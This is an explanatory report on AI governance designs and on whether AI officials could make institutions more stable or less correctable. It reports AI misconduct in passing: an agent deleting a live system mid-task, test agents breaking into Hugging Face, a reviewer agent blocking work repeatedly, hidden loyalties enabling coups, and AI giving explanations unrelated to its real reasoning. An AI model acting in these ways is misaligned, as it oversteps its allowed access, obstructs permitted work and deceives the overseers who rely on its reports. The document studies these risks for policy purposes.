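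Independent monitors could supply some of the missing pressure. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an international network, without industry funding, to look for AI systems escaping human control. The network would study conversations users have published and signs that a system was connecting to computers it shouldn't be using. The paper acknowledges that public information can't reliably reveal an escape as it happens.

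Current diplomacy is more modest. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. The G20 works by consensus, so the compact's duties may well be vague. A common format for reporting incidents would be more useful than a strong declaration, because an inspection agency could build on it later.

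Chatham House thinks that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis. It cites the Chernobyl disaster, which led to international rules on nuclear safety. Countries adopted conventions on reporting accidents and helping one another five months after the explosion in April 1986, but did not adopt one on the safety of the reactors themselves until 1994. Chatham House advises governments to prepare now so that they don't have to design everything in a panic. For AI, tested verification equipment would be among the most valuable preparations, because a crisis could not shorten five years of engineering to a few months.

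An inspection agency would be failing if it visited only the sites its members offered, or if it reported a violation and nothing followed.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that is much smarter than humans at every mental task. Its researchers see a serious risk that such a system would kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out MIRI's draft treaty:

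- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ requires approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must keep them in a monitored facility.
- Governments ban research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines the monitoring. People can keep using existing AI, and can still develop narrow applications such as self-driving cars.
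- A council led by the United States and China runs the agreement. Its members put pressure on outsiders with export controls and sanctions, and as a last resort disrupt their projects.

The limits are strict enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times as much training compute as the treaty would allow. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s seems to pose little risk now, because it would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, after four years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about three weeks. The chip rules therefore can't stay effective without the research ban, which is the hardest part of the treaty to verify.

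All five causes of failure threaten this design. MIRI's researchers estimate that even a joint American and Chinese pause would last only a couple of years before someone else caught up, so the treaty needs nearly every country that could develop frontier AI to join. Its monitors would have to find computing clusters too small for satellites to spot. There would be no rival system to show whether the ban was too strict, and the officials who tracked chips and researchers would gain powers that a government could abuse. A country that left would still have its chips and could quickly start training again.

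Scher and colleagues admit most of this. They also accept that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead, and that the political will to adopt it doesn't yet exist. They propose to introduce it in stages, and argue that governments shouldn't accept even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. They also think the race for superintelligence is more likely than the treaty to end in tyranny, since it could give a handful of people control of the most powerful technology ever built.

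If MIRI's researchers are right about the danger, even a treaty that lasted only five years could be worthwhile, because it would allow five more years to learn how to control powerful AI. They warn, however, that this may not be enough. If they are wrong, the treaty would delay medical and scientific advances for no benefit. So the case for a halt depends much more on the probability of catastrophe than on any lesson about institutions. The treaty would be failing if models from permitted training runs kept getting more capable, because this would mean that forbidden research was continuing somewhere.

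### Resilience without central control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue against trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Such attempts, they argue, would be hard to enforce and would leave society dependent on a few companies, whose failures would affect everyone. They want governments to strengthen society's defences instead. Software companies would fix weaknesses faster, public health agencies would prepare for engineered diseases, and companies would report AI accidents so that others could learn from them.

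This policy avoids most of the causes of institutional failure. A hospital can secure its computers without waiting for the Chinese or American government to act, and its staff know which machines must stay on. There is no central regulator to capture. If one country's defences work well, others can copy them.

Resilience also deals with accidents that inspectors of training runs would never see. In December 2025, according to Bollinger and colleagues, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was doing a routine bug fix when it deleted the system customers were using in order to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage. A limit on training wouldn't have prevented this, but requiring a person to approve deletions probably would have.

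However, defences can also fail. A company that neglects its security may let attackers reach its customers. Because the customers bear some of the harm, the company will tend to spend too little on security. Users may also install security fixes too slowly. If attackers need five days to build an attack from a published fix, and users take 30 days to install it, those users are exposed for 25 days.

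Scher and colleagues object that some attacks may take far fewer resources than any defence against them, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Even if defenders could eventually win, attackers might do enormous damage first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would leave much more time to adapt. The rapid growth in METR's time horizons doesn't refute their forecast, because they distinguish between what a model can do and how quickly organisations put it to use. But an attacker can use a model against hospitals and banks before they have adopted it themselves.

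Resilience is worth pursuing under almost any view of AI, since better security and public health would be useful anyway. It would be failing if attackers' head start kept growing, or if the same kind of accident kept happening after companies had reported it. Ordinary defences might not help at all against a superintelligent system that was trying to escape human control.

### When a company pauses on its own

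Companies can still restrain themselves if governments can't agree. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into further capabilities.

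The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A pause by one company can easily have an effect this small. Suppose four developers are equally likely to reach a dangerous capability first, and the winner is usually ten days ahead of the runner-up. If one developer pauses for six weeks, the date changes only in the quarter of cases where that developer would have won, and then by only ten days, because the runner-up gets there instead. The average postponement is therefore 2.5 days.

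The pause still gives Anthropic time to protect its models from theft, and tests whether a leading company can slow down without losing its customers and staff. A visible pause might also encourage other developers who want to slow down but fear doing so alone. But nobody outside Anthropic can fully check what its researchers are doing, and the company can end the pause whenever it likes. The pause has some promise as a first step towards an agreement, but it will have achieved little if no other developer has followed by the time training resumes.

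The table gives rough judgements of how seriously each cause threatens each design. Low ratings mean a design is likely to keep working as intended, but it may still be too weak to prevent a catastrophe.

| Design | Too many parties | Lost information and cost | Capture | No outside pressure | Delay | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National licensing | Low | Medium | High | Low | High | Outside testers keep finding dangers in licensed models |
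| Private governance | Low | Low | High | Low | Medium | Developers move to the easiest auditor |
| US–China agreement | Medium | High | Medium | Low | High | A powerful model appears that no declared run explains |
| Inspection agency | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High | Inspectors see only the sites that members offer |
| Halt to superintelligence | High | High | Medium | High | High | Models from permitted runs keep getting more capable |
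| Resilience | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Attackers' head start over defenders grows |
| Voluntary pause (fallback) | High | Medium | High | Low | Low | No other developer follows |

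## Whether AI could make large institutions more stable

All the institutions described so far have depended on human officials, who read slowly, misunderstand orders, hide bad news and eventually die. Several explanations of institutional failure are based on these weaknesses, which a government or inspection agency might avoid by handing much of its work to AI. It would also lose a protection, because human officials can refuse orders.

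### Which limits AI could remove

The clearest way AI could make large institutions more stable is by improving monitoring. An AI system could read every inspector's notes and report straight to the minister. If it overlooked 5 per cent of the faults, the minister would learn of 95 in every 100, compared with 59 in the earlier example, where reports passed through five levels. It still couldn't report a fault that an inspector missed or chose not to write down.

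AI might also help orders reach the bottom of an institution with less distortion. In Williamson's model, if managers at each level carry out 90 per cent of what they receive, 59 per cent of a leader's intent survives five levels. If AI managers carried out 99 per cent, 95 per cent would survive. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If three human reviewers each miss a fault 10 per cent of the time, independently, a majority will miss it less than 3 per cent of the time. Three identical copies will usually all catch it or all miss it, so the second and third add very little.

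AI speeds up drafting more than rule-making as a whole. If a rule takes 24 months and officials spend six of them writing, an instant draft still leaves 18 months of consultation, negotiation and legal challenges. Lobbyists can also use AI to send in more comments for officials to consider. Easier drafting could worsen the growing burden that Tainter described, since officials who can draft a rule with little effort have less reason to ask whether it is needed.

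AI officials need not age, though it's unclear how much this matters. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought that changes of leader were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But it also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, presumably because so many lose power for other reasons.

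A government could also employ a million AI officials without creating more ambitious families, so it might avoid the surplus of would-be leaders that Turchin describes. But the people those systems replaced could easily become that surplus. AI officials might also work together against their employer's wishes. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which OpenAI had not intended.

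### What governments use it for now

Present uses are much more modest. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports a US State Department official's estimate that the department's chatbot saves staff an average of about two hours a week, or 5 per cent of a 40-hour week. In a British trial that reported in June 2025, 20,000 civil servants using Microsoft's Copilot estimated that they saved 26 minutes a day, which is also about two hours a week. A smaller trial by Britain's Department for Business and Trade found no good evidence that the time saved had raised productivity.

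Some newer uses are riskier. The US Transportation Department is introducing an AI tool for air traffic control at airports around Washington (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). Don Beyer, a congressman from Virginia, was sceptical, though talking with the head of the aviation regulator eased some of his worries.

American agencies are also experimenting with AI in rule-making. Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn the resulting rules, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes mounting concern that agencies will find such decisions harder to explain and defend. Record-keeping could add to the difficulty, because under National Archives guidance an agency's use of AI does not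 automatically create a federal record (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). A judge who reviews a rule years later may therefore have the final text but not everything the model and its users wrote while drafting it.

Government agencies may drop human review of AI because they can't afford it, whether or not the AI has become reliable enough to do without it. Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff or contractors to do it. He would still give AI agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at the border agency, wanted to keep humans in the loop.

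### How an institution might last a million years

Finnveden and his co-authors consider what would be possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that it could keep an institution's goals fixed for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The argument has four steps:

1. *Store the goals.* Written constitutions leave gaps, because their authors can't answer questions about cases they never imagined. An institution could instead store a whole AI system that understood its goals, and consult it about new cases. Error-correcting codes would keep the data intact, and copies in many places would survive local disasters.
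2. *Build AI officials that pursue those goals.* Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. But the institution would need only human-level AI, and if it had no rivals it could afford slow and expensive ways of checking its systems.
3. *Stop the goals from drifting.* Officials learn on the job, and learning might change what they want. The institution could regularly reset them to an earlier, tested version. For an important decision, it could start up several fresh copies of the original, brief each one differently and compare their answers.
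4. *Prevent anyone from overthrowing it.* AI systems would run the army, the power stations and the tax office, so no strike or mutiny could stop them. They could also watch everybody else.

The surveillance would be expensive at first. Finnveden et al. estimate that renting roughly a human brain's worth of computing power in 2022 cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year for each person watched around the clock. They report that computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade. A decade at those rates would cut the annual cost per person to between about $290 and $14,600.

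An institution would need an annual hazard rate of about 1 in 1.4 million to have an even chance of lasting a million years. The ancient empires in Arbesman's sample had a rate of about 1 in 220, more than 6,000 times higher. Backups make such a large improvement more plausible. If an institution has ten sites, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of destruction in any year, and always rebuilds what it loses, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰.

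That figure holds only if the sites fail independently. A flaw in software that all ten run could disable them together. If the chance of this were 1 in 10,000 each year, the institution would last about 10,000 years on average, however many sites it built. That is far longer than any state has lasted, but only a hundredth of a million years. Finnveden and his co-authors recognise this problem and name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control such an institution would need.

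They also accept that alien civilisations or the exhaustion of usable resources could end the institution, or that it could stop because its own goals required it to. They call the first and last steps solid and the middle two less certain. They claim only that such an institution is feasible, and leave open whether anyone would build one.

Getting agreement to create the institution may be harder than any of the four steps. The million-year claim assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set the institution up and let it defend itself. The Baruch Plan failed to get agreement even though only two parties were essential. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that AI could help here too, because rival governments could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise and give them the power to enforce it, without having to rely on each other's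 promises. But each government would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the design, which is a harder version of the verification problem that existing treaties have.

### An institution that nobody can correct

A very stable institution with good goals would be valuable because it might protect basic rights or enforce a permanent ban on a terrible weapon. But if its goals were bad, it would be a disaster, since the usual ways of getting rid of a bad government would no longer work. If the European empires of 1750 had had AI that could make them this stable, they might have made slavery permanent, which many respectable people at the time would have supported.

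One answer is to make the procedure for choosing policies permanent while allowing the policies themselves to change. Finnveden and his co-authors mention an institution that would resist every source of change except a few that people had endorsed, such as voting. This is much safer than making particular laws permanent, but it works only if voters can tell what the institution is doing.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, doubts that AI would make a large institution more stable if the institution was run by an AI far more capable than any human. Existing checks depend on overseers being able to roughly follow what the people they oversee are doing. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint a different one. Rost argues that these checks would all fail at once if nobody could judge the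 AI's performance.

If three independent checks each miss a serious error one time in five, all three will miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. But if all three depend on the same legislators understanding the same AI, they could all miss it as often as one time in five.

Rost thinks that good design could limit what such an AI is allowed to decide and help other institutions survive its failure. But he sees no institutional fix for decisions that citizens can't understand. His analysis assumes a single AI, and he acknowledges that several with different aims might check one another. The analysis also applies much less to an AI system that sorts applications or compares inspection reports, because an official can redo a sample of that work by hand.

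### Whether states serve people because they need them

An AI administration might neglect its citizens even if every system in it followed its instructions exactly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states look after their citizens partly because they need them. Governments depend on workers for taxes, on soldiers for defence and on officials to carry out orders. This dependence has given rulers a reason to educate the population and extend political rights. That reason would weaken if AI did most of the work and ran the police, and if most tax revenue came from the profits of AI's owners.

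Kulveit and colleagues' main evidence is the "rentier state", which is funded by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxing its people. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and tend to be less responsive to everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would push governments in this direction even if no one wanted the result. A country that kept its human officials on principle might fall behind one that replaced them with AI.

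Rentier states are suggestive evidence, but there are exceptions. Norway was already an established democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. Rich countries also spend heavily on pensioners, few of whom work or serve in the army, because pensioners vote. So a state can keep serving people it doesn't need if the institutions that protect them are already strong. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its courts, police and army. No state has ever been able to do without its people altogether, so there is no historical case that could settle the question.

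Another objection, raised in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that such scenarios assume AI will progress without interruption while people gradually lose power. Voters who were losing their jobs might interrupt that progress, as the communities that rejected data centres in November 2026 did on a small scale, but they would have to act while their votes and labour still counted.

The remedies are difficult for a similar reason. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and measuring how much influence people still have. But the more money a restriction costs, the more governments and companies gain by evading it, and the countries with the fewest restrictions may become the most powerful. Sharing the proceeds of AI could also make citizens more dependent on the state, because they would live on its payments instead of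 funding it with their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this, and they expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps.

### Fewer people who can refuse

A ruler who wants to seize absolute power has always needed a lot of help. If a coup requires 1,000 soldiers and officials, and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.004 per cent. If AI did most of the work and the plotters needed only ten people, that chance would be about 90 per cent.

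*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him personally. Somebody at an AI company could build secret loyalties into models that the government later uses. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack. The paper recommends that AI systems obey the law above any individual, that independent auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that several bodies share access to the most powerful models.

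These dangers come from the same qualities that make AI officials attractive. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments may like AI because it doesn't build its own power base or challenge orders out of personal conviction. Leaders who fear corrupt or rebellious officials have good reason to want these qualities, but so do leaders planning a coup. Rules about whose orders an AI official must refuse therefore matter as much as how well it carries out the orders it accepts.

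AI officials might also pursue aims that nobody gave them, and copying makes this more dangerous. Imagine an agency with 1,000 human inspectors, ten of whom are corrupt. The other 990 have a fair chance of exposing them. If the agency replaces all 1,000 with copies of a model that has a 1 per cent chance of a serious hidden flaw, the expected number of bad inspectors is still ten, but there is now a 99 per cent chance of having none and a 1 per cent chance of having 1,000. Using models from several developers would reduce this risk, unless they had all learned the same flaw.

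### Seven old governments as teams of AI agents

Some researchers have started to test how the organisation of AI agents affects their work. In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) built seven teams of five to ten agents, each modelled on a historical government. In the team based on China's Tang dynasty, one agent planned the work, another could send the plan back for revision, and six "ministries" then carried it out in parallel. The Athenian team had seven voters.

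Fei and colleagues ran each team on three language models and two benchmarks. PinchBench has 23 office tasks, such as managing a calendar or drafting an email. ClaweBench has 104 longer, multi-step tasks. The table shows the average scores of the best and worst teams, with a single agent for comparison.

| Model and benchmark | Best team | Worst team | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5, PinchBench | Tang, 88% | US federal, 43% | 31% |
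| Kimi K2.5, PinchBench | Mongol, 67% | Soviet, 9% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, PinchBench | Edo Japan, 88% | Tang, 27% | 64% |
| MiniMax M2.5, ClaweBench | Qin–Han China, 50% | US federal, 38% | 45% |
| Kimi K2.5, ClaweBench | Soviet, 56% | Edo Japan, 48% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ClaweBench | Qin–Han China, 25% | US federal, 16% | 20% |

No government was best throughout. The Soviet team came last with Kimi on one benchmark and first with the same model on the other. The gaps between teams were much smaller on the longer tasks, at 8 to 12 points. A single task could change some of the rankings, since one PinchBench task is worth about four points, roughly Tang's lead over Edo Japan with MiniMax.

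The experiment provides very little evidence about human states. Its agents paid no taxes, had no careers to advance and faced no invaders. Most teams finished a task in fewer than seven steps, so they had no time to decay or accumulate obsolete offices, whereas the real Tang dynasty lasted 289 years. A model's skill at email is also no evidence of why that dynasty fell. The teams differed in their written personas as well as their structure, and either could have affected their scores.

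It is more informative about how to organise AI administrators. The Tang team's reviewer worked well with MiniMax, but with Kimi it rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached the limit of 32 steps without its approval. The American team had five review stages, any of which could end a task, and did badly on PinchBench with all three models. Adding a reviewer doesn't automatically make an AI system more reliable, and a government that switches to a different AI model should test the whole system again.

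### Which rules to let AI write

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for guidance in administrative law, the body of law that controls government agencies. Legislatures already delegate decisions to agencies that know more than they do and may not share their aims. American law deals with this in several ways that Caputo would extend to AI:

- Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be very explicit if it wants to delegate a question of major importance.
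- An agency must consider the evidence and give its true reasons, so that a court can check the process even if it can't judge the science.
- People affected by a rule can comment on it before it takes effect, and they often know things that the agency doesn't.

One of Caputo's examples is deciding when a new AI model needs a full safety evaluation. An AI system with clear instructions could analyse the evidence and propose a threshold, which an accountable person would accept or reject. Caputo would also let AI decide where a company's safety testers should look for problems, with a person approving any large shift. People should keep much tighter control of decisions such as how the military may use autonomous AI.

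The requirement to give true reasons is the hardest to apply to AI. An agency that invents a justification may leave emails and drafts that contradict it, but an AI system can produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Caputo hopes researchers will learn to read models' reasoning well enough to check it better than courts can check the reasoning of human officials. Until then, agencies should at least keep the instructions, drafts and test results behind any rule that AI helped to write, even where the National Archives doesn't require it.

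The people who approve AI-drafted rules also have to review them properly. If AI drafts 100 rules a month and an agency's lawyers can properly study only five, the other 95 must either wait or pass almost unread. The agency should delegate to AI only as many rules as its staff can review, although it would then lose most of the speed that made AI attractive. Staff cuts like those Rojas described would lower that number further.
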